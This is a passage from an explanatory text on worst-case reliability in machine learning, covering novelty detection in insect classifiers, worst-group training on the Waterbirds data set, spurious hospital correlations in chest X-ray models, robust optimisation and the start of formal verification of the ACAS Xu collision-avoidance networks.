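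Entomologists supplied 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, which covered most of these insects in the US Pacific Northwest. The system classified about 90 per cent of specimens correctly, as Dietterich reported in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024). When the group considered using it on real samples, they realised that a kicknet also picks up leaves, twigs, worms and other insects. The United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect. All the test specimens came from the 54 groups, so the 90 per cent figure did not measure how the system would handle anything else in the net. Worst-case reliability here depends on how the system handles every kind of object that may turn up in a sample, including kinds absent from training.

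### Why a leaf becomes a stonefly

The classifier computes a score for each of the 54 groups and outputs the group with the highest score. This divides the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one for each group, so the system labels even a photograph of a leaf as an insect.

This follows from discriminative training, which teaches a system only to tell the groups apart. Generative training builds a model of what each group looks like, which might show that a leaf resembles none of them. Dietterich's group followed standard practice and chose discriminative training because it usually gives higher accuracy on the known groups. The shift bound does not help, because leaves never occur in training.

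More data of the same kind does not remove the problem. SpeciesNet, a wildlife classifier, was trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species, but *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) lists it among the systems that cannot identify a species missing from their training data.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

The simplest remedy is to let the classifier abstain, giving no label when its confidence is below a threshold. Dietterich's group hoped that leaves and unknown insects would fall near the boundaries between regions, where confidence is low, and sometimes they did. But a threshold strict enough to reject most novel objects also rejects many known insects. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the share of known insects rejected equals the share of novel objects accepted, was more than 20 per cent.

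Suppose a sample contains 1,000 specimens, of which 300 are novel, and take the rate as exactly 20 per cent:

| | Accepted and labelled | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 700 known specimens | 560 | 140 |
| 300 novel specimens | 60 | 240 |

The system labels 620 specimens, and 60 of those labels must be wrong because the right answer is not among the 54. An expert must examine the other 380, including 140 that the system could have handled. This is still better than never abstaining. If the classifier is right on 90 per cent of known specimens, about 504 of its 620 labels are correct, compared with only 630 of 1,000 without abstention. Dietterich nevertheless called the error rate "unacceptably high".

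Low confidence is a poor sign of novelty because novelty is only one of its causes. The lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) also list ambiguous features, unreliable labels and a shortage of similar training examples. A blurred photograph of a known mayfly may therefore get low confidence. The classifier also gives high confidence to a leaf whose features lie deep inside the stonefly region.

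### Scores for novelty

Dietterich's group therefore tried putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector gives each image *x* an anomaly score *A*(*x*). If the score is above a threshold τ, the system rejects the image; otherwise, the classifier labels it.

The most direct score is the distance from *x* to the nearest training example. The average distance to several neighbours is less sensitive to one odd example. The local outlier factor divides this average by the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, so a specimen from a widely scattered group does not look novel merely because of the scatter.

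An isolation forest approximates such distances with less computation. The algorithm picks one measurement at random, such as wing length, and splits the training examples at a random value of it. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every example is alone. An unusual example tends to end up alone after a few splits, while one in a dense cluster needs many. The algorithm builds hundreds of these trees and gives a high anomaly score to an input that needs few splits on average.

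Dietterich tested an isolation forest on data about printed letters. He trained it on A and B and measured how well it separated them from the other 24. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the novel letters, he had to accept false alarms on 50 per cent of the known ones. At those rates, in the sample of 1,000 specimens, the system would miss at most 15 novel insects but reject 350 of the 700 known ones.

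With neural networks, researchers usually measure distances between features, the numbers the network computes from an image just before its final scores. The network produces one final score, called a logit, for each class. It converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This conversion discards information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, logits of 12 and 6 give the first class a probability of 99.8 per cent, and so do logits of 3 and −3. The largest logit is 12 in the first case and 3 in the second, so a low maximum logit can indicate a new species even when the predicted class has a high probability.

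Dietterich's 2024 talk includes a comparison by his student Risheek Garrepalli on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The comparison treated 80 kinds as known and 20 as novel. It used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

| Novelty score | AUROC |
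|---|---|
| Low largest logit | 0.72 |
| Probabilities spread over many classes | 0.68 |
| Low largest probability | 0.67 |
| Isolation forest on the features | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor on the features | 0.44 |

Neither distance method did better than guessing. The largest logit did best, but it still ranked a novel image below a known one in more than a quarter of pairs.

### The familiarity hypothesis

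Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation for these results. A feature typically becomes active when a certain pattern, such as a type of wing, is present in the image. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the activations of the features, the logit for class *k* is a weighted sum of them:

logit for class *k* = *w*₁ₖ*z*₁ + *w*₂ₖ*z*₂ + …

Training produces features that help separate the known classes. A novel object contains fewer of the patterns these features respond to, so fewer features become active and all the logits tend to be low. The hypothesis is that a low maximum logit mainly reflects this absence of familiar features. The network may have no feature for what is new about the object.

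Dietterich and Guyer studied a network trained on six classes of small photographs. They found that an image of a known class strongly activated about ten features on average, and a novel image only about six. In plots of the features, the known classes formed clusters away from the centre, and most novel images were in the middle. This helps explain why distance methods fail, since they look for novel images on the outside.

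To check that the missing features came from the object and not its background, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, trains and bicycles, and kept seven others as novel, including cats and buses. They blurred the object in each known image and left the background unchanged. If a feature became less active, it had been responding to the object. For 857 images of novel objects, they measured how much each type of feature lowered the largest logit compared with its average for known images. In the image that looked most novel, the logit was about 7.5 points lower, and 6.2 of those points came from features that normally signal a familiar object. The same type of feature accounted for nearly all the variation between images. Some novel objects activated these features as strongly as known objects do, so the score did not identify them as novel.

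The hypothesis also implies that hiding part of a known object should make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known objects with unblurred novel ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing. The hypothesis further implies that the largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. On a version of CIFAR-100 with ten known and ten novel classes, the largest logit scored 0.76 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.54.

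That ranking does not hold everywhere. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) compared 38 methods on photographs of moths from three regions. For novel species native to the area around north-eastern North America, the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance both scored about 0.74, while the largest probability scored 0.87. The results for western Europe were similar. They do not refute the hypothesis, because the largest probability also depends on familiar features, but they do show that the score that works best on CIFAR-100 may not work best on insects.

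If the hypothesis is right, this kind of novelty detection can miss something new when familiar features are also present. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. The head, legs and trunk activate the usual elephant features, so the elephant logit is high, and the classifier ignores the wings. The same can happen when an image contains both a familiar object and a novel one. If a car's camera shows a mattress sliding off a lorry, the lorry can keep the largest logit high, so the detector misses the mattress. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. That would help with the mattress if the locating system finds it, but not with the wings, which are part of the elephant.

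### What can be guaranteed

Engineers can control false alarms by scoring known specimens held back from training and setting the threshold so that only 5 per cent exceed it. They can't control missed novelties this way because nobody has labelled examples of unknown kinds. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee results better than chance without some assumption about which novelties matter.

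Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed what such an assumption can buy. Dietterich was one of the authors, and a survey of freshwater insects was their main example. Their method needs a clean set of known specimens and an unlabelled mixture, such as the contents of ordinary kicknets, in which a share α of specimens is novel. For any threshold *s*, let *F*₀(*s*) be the share of known specimens that score at or below *s*, *F*ₘ(*s*) the same share for the mixture and *F*ₐ(*s*) the same share for novel specimens. The mixture consists of the other two, so

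*F*ₘ(*s*) = (1 − α)*F*₀(*s*) + α*F*ₐ(*s*)

Engineers can measure *F*ₘ and *F*₀, and if they know α they can solve for the share of novelties that the detector would miss:

*F*ₐ(*s*) = [*F*ₘ(*s*) − (1 − α)*F*₀(*s*)] ÷ α

Suppose 30 per cent of the mixture is novel, and at some threshold 90 per cent of the known specimens and 66 per cent of the mixture score at or below it. The detector then misses (0.66 − 0.7 × 0.9) ÷ 0.3, or 10 per cent, of the novelties. An engineer who wants to miss only 5 per cent can lower the threshold until the formula gives that figure, without labelling any novel specimens.

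Both measured shares contain sampling error, and dividing by α magnifies it. Liu and colleagues proved that the true miss rate exceeds the target by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each set contains more than

½ ln[2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

specimens. For a target of 5 per cent, an extra error of at most 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 28,000 specimens per set when 30 per cent of the mixture is novel. When only 1 per cent is novel, it comes to about 35 million. The theorem is cautious, and in their experiments much smaller sets often came close to the target. But the quadratic growth is a serious obstacle in safety work, where the dangerous novelties are usually rare.

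The guarantee on missed novelties holds however poor the anomaly detector is, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. On six standard data sets, between 3.6 and 26.9 per cent of known examples set off an alarm. The method also works if engineers know only an upper limit on α, but overestimating α by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points. In *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2021) explained that the data do not in general determine α. His group had found a way to estimate a lower limit with high confidence, but the theorem needs an upper limit.

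The method assumes that future novel specimens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. This is reasonable for a stream that biologists sample every year with the same net. The assumption fails if a new species invades. Liu and colleagues say it also does not suit settings with an adversary, who could choose novelties that the detector scores as normal.

Conformal prediction outputs a list of labels instead of one, and guarantees that the list contains the right label with a stated probability. For the insect classifier, an engineer could hold back 999 known specimens and give each an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its correct group. The engineer takes the 950th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new specimen, the list contains every group whose error score would be at or below the cut-off. If the new specimen comes from the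 same distribution as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the list contains the correct group at least 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds however good or bad the classifier is, though a bad one produces long lists.

This guarantee holds only on average, so the list could omit the correct label every time for a group that makes up 2 per cent of the specimens. Dietterich cites a theorem by Barber and colleagues that rules out the corresponding guarantee for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution. The guarantee also fails when the distribution changes. The correct label for a novel insect is never on the list, so if 30 per cent of specimens are novel, a list that is right 95 per cent of the time for known groups is right only about 67 per cent of the time overall. Dietterich also tried using conformal prediction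 to flag novelties in the letter test, but the isolation forest did better.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier if the user can wait, because a monitoring program can compare the latest few hundred inputs with the few hundred before them and report when the two batches differ. A biologist who analyses a stream once a year loses little by waiting for a full batch, but a self-driving car has to respond the first time it encounters a mattress in the road.

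### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

Dietterich's eighth proposal in 2016 was to keep expanding the model. Since then, developers have trained foundation models, large networks that learn from huge, general collections of images and text before being adapted to a task. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich said that such a model represents nearly everything its designers know about. A one-wheeled electric skateboard might still be new to it, but the model should have enough features to distinguish the skateboard from known objects.

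The familiarity hypothesis supports this argument. Dietterich and Guyer compare neural networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment, which were raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines and became virtually blind to lines in the other direction. Training on more varied data should give a network features that represent more of the world. When they added 80 classes to the training data of a network that had to recognise ten, its AUROC for detecting novel classes rose from 0.76 to 0.89, although the novel classes were not among the 80.

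Pretraining helped with insects too. Chen and colleagues started one network from BioCLIP, a foundation model for recognising species, and another from ImageNet weights, then trained both on Central American moths. With the largest probability as the score, the BioCLIP network reached an AUROC of 0.90 on novel species from the surrounding area, and the ImageNet network reached 0.85. They left out species that BioCLIP had already seen, so the gain came from better features rather than memory of the test species.

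Even so, pretrained models are much better at detecting novelties that look unlike anything known. *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to identify species. For each photograph, the system retrieves the 16 most similar species from a reference collection of 10,000. The model compares the photograph with four examples of each and either names a species or declares the photograph novel. It correctly declared 99.9 per cent of aircraft novel, but only 49.4 per cent of flowers and 15.6 per cent of butterflies from species outside the collection. The underlying models had probably come across many of these butterflies in pretraining, yet the system usually failed to notice that the right species was missing from the 16 candidates.

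An ordinary confidence threshold did worse on the butterflies. When set so that it did not harm the identification of known species, it caught 0.4 per cent of the novel ones. A stricter setting caught 9.2 per cent but lost about 3 per cent of the correct identifications. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to mistake novel categories for similar known ones with high confidence. This is a serious weakness in a stream survey, where a novel find is more likely to be an unknown mayfly than something that looks nothing like an insect.

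A general model can also avoid naming novel species by naming very few species at all. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on insects, half of them so rare that the models had almost certainly never trained on pictures of them. The instructions were to answer "Unknown" when unsure. Claude 3 Opus handled 88 per cent of the rare insects correctly, the joint best result, but it did not name a species for any of the 200 photographs of better-known ones. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61 per cent of the better-known insects but handled only 55 per cent of the rare ones correctly. Much stronger models have since replaced all 12, so these percentages are out of date, but the test still shows why anyone who reports a detection rate should also report false alarms.

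The best recent results come from specialised training. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used photographs of thousands of additional moth species to learn a separate boundary around each known species. They matched each additional species with the known ones it most resembled, so the network learned to distinguish known species from their lookalikes. On Chen and colleagues' Central American moths, the system reached an AUROC of 0.96 for novel species from the surrounding area and correctly identified about 95 per cent of the known species.

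Tan and colleagues also tested the system on 197 photographs that Chen and colleagues had collected from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The photographs show 133 species absent from the training data, and DNA evidence suggests that 59 of them are new to science. At a threshold that classified 95 per cent of one kind of image (known or novel) correctly, the system misjudged 16.1 per cent of the other kind. Its equal error rate was therefore between 5 and 16.1 per cent, compared with more than 20 per cent for Dietterich's classifier. The comparison is rough because the insects and photographs differ, but the improvement is probably real.

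Rates like these can still leave experts with many false alarms to check when unfamiliar species are rare. The Central American test set contains 18,163 photographs of known moths. A detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 900 of them. Even if it also flagged all 197 photographs from the island, more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

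## Bird photographs and training for the worst group

Novelty detection deals with objects that are missing from the training data. A classifier can also fail on kinds of input that are in the data but rare. Engineers can address this failure more directly, because they can measure it and train the model to reduce it. The best-known experiment divides photographs of birds into four groups and measures worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

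### Four groups of photographs

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a picture of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. The 4,795 training images include about 3,500 landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 180 landbirds on water, but only 56 waterbirds on land.

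The researchers used empirical risk minimisation to further train ResNet-50, a standard pretrained image network, on these pictures. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent, not much better than guessing at random. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of the mix, so by the scenario bound the network could have misclassified all of them and still reached the same average.

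The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a study of how researchers use the term, it typically means a correlation that holds in the training data but not in the data the model is later used on.

### Why the network learns the background

A network that used only the background would classify 95 per cent of the training images correctly. A network with millions of parameters can memorise the remaining images, of which there are about 240. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, but memorising 56 waterbirds on land did little to help it recognise new ones.

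Training can favour the background even when the bird alone would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied simple linear classifiers on tasks that a model could solve perfectly without the background, and found two causes. The first is geometric, because training tends towards the rule that separates the classes with the smallest weights. If the background already separates most examples, the other features have to separate only the exceptions, which takes smaller weights than separating everything. The second is statistical. The background agrees with most labels, so the algorithm gives it a large weight early in training. Once the classifier gets most examples right, the loss and the corrections are small, so this weight can take an extremely long time to disappear.

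### From the mean loss to the largest group loss

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the model with the lowest value of

sum over groups of (group's share of the data) × (average loss on the group)

Waterbirds on land count for 1.2 per cent of this sum. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the sum with a maximum, and looked for the model with the lowest value of

largest, over all groups, of (average loss on the group)

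The worst-group loss does not depend on each group's share of the data, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. In any mix of the four groups, the average loss is a weighted average of the four group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model with a low loss on its worst group therefore has a low average loss in every such mix. The method's full name is group distributionally robust optimisation.

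The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step of training has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, then pick a training image from it.
2. Compute the network's loss on the image and multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small fixed number.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on this image, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

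Suppose all four weights are 0.25, η is 0.1 and a waterbird on land has a loss of 2. Its group's weight is multiplied by e^0.2, or 1.22, and after the division it is 0.29, while the others fall to 0.24. Groups with high losses gain weight until the network improves on them. The algorithm takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which means roughly that it has a single valley. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the evidence there is experimental.

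### Why the new objective needed regularisation

With the usual training settings, the new objective raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. The network had to recognise blond hair, and its worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with either objective.

Both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. If the loss on every image is close to zero, so are the average loss and the largest group loss. A network that has memorised the exceptions is therefore nearly optimal by both standards. The algorithm has little left to correct, because the network's failures appear only on new images.

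Sagawa and colleagues then strengthened the regularisation so that the network could no longer memorise everything. In one version they multiplied the usual penalty on large parameters by 10,000, and in another they stopped training after one pass through the data. The table gives the results on new Waterbirds images, in per cent.

| Training settings | Average, ordinary objective | Average, worst-group objective | Worst group, ordinary objective | Worst group, worst-group objective |
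|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| One pass | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

Regularisation alone made the network much less accurate on the worst group. A regularised network cannot fit every training image, and under the ordinary objective, errors on a rare group add least to the loss. The worst-group objective makes the network fit the rare group too. Because regularisation stops it from doing so by memorising the images, more of what it learns carries over to new ones.

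Even then, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant chosen by trial. This term is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group, whose images the model is more likely to memorise. With the strong penalty, the added term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

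### Adversaries with a budget

Worst-group training is a form of robust optimisation, the first of Dietterich's eight proposals. In Waterbirds, the imagined adversary picks the mix of groups.

A limit on the adversary matters even more when many things can go wrong at once. Suppose the haulier's route uses ten roads, and each may take up to an hour longer than expected. If the adversary can cause the full delay on every road, the haulier must allow ten extra hours. If the adversary has a budget of two hours to divide among the roads, two extra hours are enough. Dietterich recommended budgets of this kind, partly because they can keep the calculation easy. A linear programme with a budgeted adversary is still a linear programme, provided straight-line formulas also describe the changes the adversary may make.

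Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, based their equivalence between regularisation and a budgeted adversary on an exact formula. A linear support vector machine gives each input *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*, a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. The loss on an example is zero if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Otherwise it rises in a straight line as the score moves the wrong way. Suppose an adversary may move the training examples by a total distance of *c*. Xu and colleagues proved that

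largest total loss the adversary can cause = total loss on the original examples + *c* × ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector. The right-hand side is what ordinary regularised training minimises.

Moving an example by a distance *d* can worsen its score by at most *d* × ‖*w*‖, so the whole budget can add at most *c* × ‖*w*‖ to the loss. The adversary can add exactly this much by using the whole budget on an example that the classifier already gets wrong, because moving that example further in the wrong direction always increases its loss. The theorem therefore assumes that no linear rule classifies all the training examples correctly. If the adversary could move every example by *c*, the penalty could be multiplied by the number of examples, which is why Xu and colleagues considered that version too conservative.

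An adversary who slightly alters examples is different from one who changes how common each group is. The Waterbirds results show why this difference matters, although the theorem does not cover ResNet-50. Training with the ordinary objective and a strong penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of only 21.3 per cent.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

A planner whose results depend on chance can be similarly cautious by maximising the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Dietterich thought this caution was natural for retirement savings, or for managing an endangered species when the plan with a good average result leads to extinction a quarter of the time.

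Conditional value at risk is also the lowest average return that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities within a limit. Suppose a plan has ten equally likely returns, 1 to 10. Its conditional value at risk at 20 per cent is the mean of the two lowest returns, 1 and 2, which is 1.5. Now suppose an adversary can multiply each probability by any factor up to 1/0.2, or five, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The adversary lowers the average most by raising the probabilities of 1 and 2 from 0.1 to 0.5 each and reducing the others to zero, which also gives an average of 1.5.

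In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended this to plans with many steps. They used a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the available actions and their costs, and includes a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Their adversary may multiply the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any course of events must not exceed 1/α. If α is one tenth, an adversary who makes one bad turn five times as likely can make the later ones at most twice as likely in total. Chow and colleagues proved that the highest average cost this adversary can cause equals the conditional value at risk, so the choice of α sets how large an error in the transition model the plan allows for. The plan has no protection against events with zero probability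 in the model, because multiplying zero still gives zero.

Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the best plan. It can fail, although the equivalence itself still holds. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the algorithm picks an inferior plan, no matter how finely it divides the levels of risk. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found that the algorithm can overestimate the conditional value at risk of the plan it returns, so the plan may be less cautious than it appears. They also proved that, in some problems, no single plan of the kind the algorithm looks for is best at every level of risk, and they advise training a separate plan for each level.

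### The same failure between hospitals

In medicine, the hospital may be the equivalent of the bird's background. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH X-rays and 1.0 per cent from Indiana.

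Zech and colleagues trained a network on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together. They measured its AUROC, the probability that an X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without.

| New X-rays from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and the NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| The NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did no worse in Indiana than within either of the hospitals that had supplied its training data. Its score of 0.931 was high because it could raise the score by telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. A network can easily learn to recognise the hospital. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, helped by clues such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

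Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the score there is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. A further experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Zech and colleagues sampled the same number of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When 5 per cent of patients at both had it, the network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger correlation between hospital and pneumonia raised the test score on those hospitals but made the network worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana.

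Adding data from more hospitals does not reliably solve the problem. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested combinations of four collections of chest X-rays and found that adding a collection often made the model worse, because the differences between hospitals became a new spurious correlation. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* (January 2026) reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another, even though their average accuracy there remained high.

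### Someone has to name the groups

Worst-group training needs a list of groups and a label that assigns each training image to one of them. These groups can be hard to define. For example, patients at two hospitals may differ in many ways, and developers may not know which difference matters.

The list of groups does not have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without giving the algorithm labels for which portraits showed men. Instead they gave it a related label, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person was smiling. With the resulting 64 groups, accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent using the correct groups and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training. Choosing lipstick as a label still required someone to suspect that sex was involved.

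Later methods need less labelling. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares a new method with eight others. Of those eight, only worst-group training requires a group label for every training image. Four of the others require group labels only for the validation set, a smaller collection that engineers use to choose settings. One of these four, Just Train Twice, trains a network in the ordinary way, then trains a second, giving extra weight to the images the first got wrong. But even a labelled validation set is an advantage. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings would be harder with a skewed one.

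The guarantee covers any mix of the four groups but assumes that the kinds of images within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods when this assumption fails, by changing which species appeared in the smallest Waterbirds group. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. A method that also let the adversary alter the images within each group kept its accuracy high, but it also requires choosing how far the adversary may alter them.

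A similar problem affects medical systems. *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (MIT, 2024) describes networks that researchers retrained to reduce differences in accuracy between groups of patients. This worked best for patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, and the differences reappeared at other hospitals.

### The price of caution

When Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method over a wider range of settings, worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7 to 91.4 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 97.0 to 93.5. Suppose a user photographs 1,000 birds in the same mix as the training data, and the ordinary network does worst on waterbirds on land, which appear in about 12 of the photographs. Worst-group training prevents about three errors on those 12 and causes about 38 on the rest. It is worth using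 if the mix is likely to change, or if an error on the rare group is at least twelve times as harmful as any other. That is probably not the case when identifying birds, but it would easily be the case if the rare error were missing a pedestrian in snow.

Training against other adversaries would reduce performance more. The adversary in worst-group training can make waterbirds on land 86 times as common, but it must reweight every image in the group equally. An adversary that could reweight single images would concentrate on the hardest images of every kind, including any with wrong labels, and the model would be trained for a mix of inputs that will never occur in practice. The National Academies report warns that a single robust model may be so conservative that it performs poorly. It suggests research on combining several models, or switching between them as conditions change.

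### Simpler remedies and larger models

An engineer who has the group labels could instead show the network equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent, only 3.4 points less than worst-group training. But on a language task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling scored 64.8 per cent on the worst group, slightly less than ordinary training, while worst-group training scored 77.7. Equal sampling cannot adjust for some groups being harder to learn than others. If the loss is convex, some fixed set of group weights leads to the best worst-group model, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem.

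The choice of images within each group matters too. *Mind the Tail* (2026) covers methods that train on a selected part of the data. With a random selection from Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 52.3 per cent, and controlling how many images came from each group raised it to 63.7 per cent. With the same number from each group, selecting easy images gave 64.0 per cent and selecting difficult ones gave 52.2 per cent.

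Retraining the whole network may not be necessary. *HSFM* (2026) is based on the idea that a network trained on Waterbirds often has useful features for recognizing the bird, but its last layer combines them poorly. The method therefore adjusts only the last layer.

The best results so far come from large pretrained models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adapts vision-language models so that their representation of an object changes little when the background does. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land. Worst-group training cannot work in that case, because two of the four groups have no training images. Pretraining is therefore probably the better solution for backgrounds today. But the designers knew that the background was the problem, and a hospital that does not suspect its scanners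 would not know what to correct for.

### What causal models would add

Dietterich's sixth proposal, causal models, applies to Waterbirds. A bird's species determines the shape of its bill and feet wherever it stands, but the background depends on where the photographer found it. A classifier that used only the bird's shape would work on backgrounds that nobody had listed as a group, such as a car park.

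The need is greater when a misleading correlation holds everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a network could score well at every hospital, since they all use tubes, but miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated. Worst-group training with hospitals as the groups would not reveal this. A causal model would represent the tube as a result of the diagnosis, so it would not treat a missing tube as evidence of a healthy lung.

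The National Academies report sets the goal of guaranteeing that safety-critical systems learn only relationships with a causal basis, but there is no practical way to do this yet. Existing methods often need controlled interventions, which change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Sagawa and colleagues could do this by pasting a picture of a gull onto a forest background, but doctors cannot withhold a chest tube from a patient who needs one to improve a training set.

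## An aircraft collision-avoidance network and formal proof

Training for the worst group makes failures in that group rarer, but it does not guarantee a correct result on the next photograph. A formal proof can cover every input in a region, if someone can describe that region. The best-known attempt at such a proof concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to advise its own aircraft whether to turn.

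Engineers originally stored the collision-avoidance advice in a 2-gigabyte table. They later trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that a prototype of these networks follows rules that experts would expect it to.

The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Each network handles one combination of the last two and takes the other five as inputs. It has 300 hidden units and computes a score for each of five possible outputs, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One output is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The others are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees a second and strong left and right turns at 3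 degrees a second.

Because there are so few inputs, experts can write rules that specify a range for each one. For example, a network must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. A network is reliable in the worst case if it follows a rule for every combination of inputs within the rule's ranges. Testing cannot establish this. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, a perfect record in that many independent encounters would put the failure rate below two in a million, but only for that mix of encounters.

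### From a rule to a search

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers write this operation as max(0, total) and call it a ReLU. Verification turns a rule about such a network into a search for an exception:

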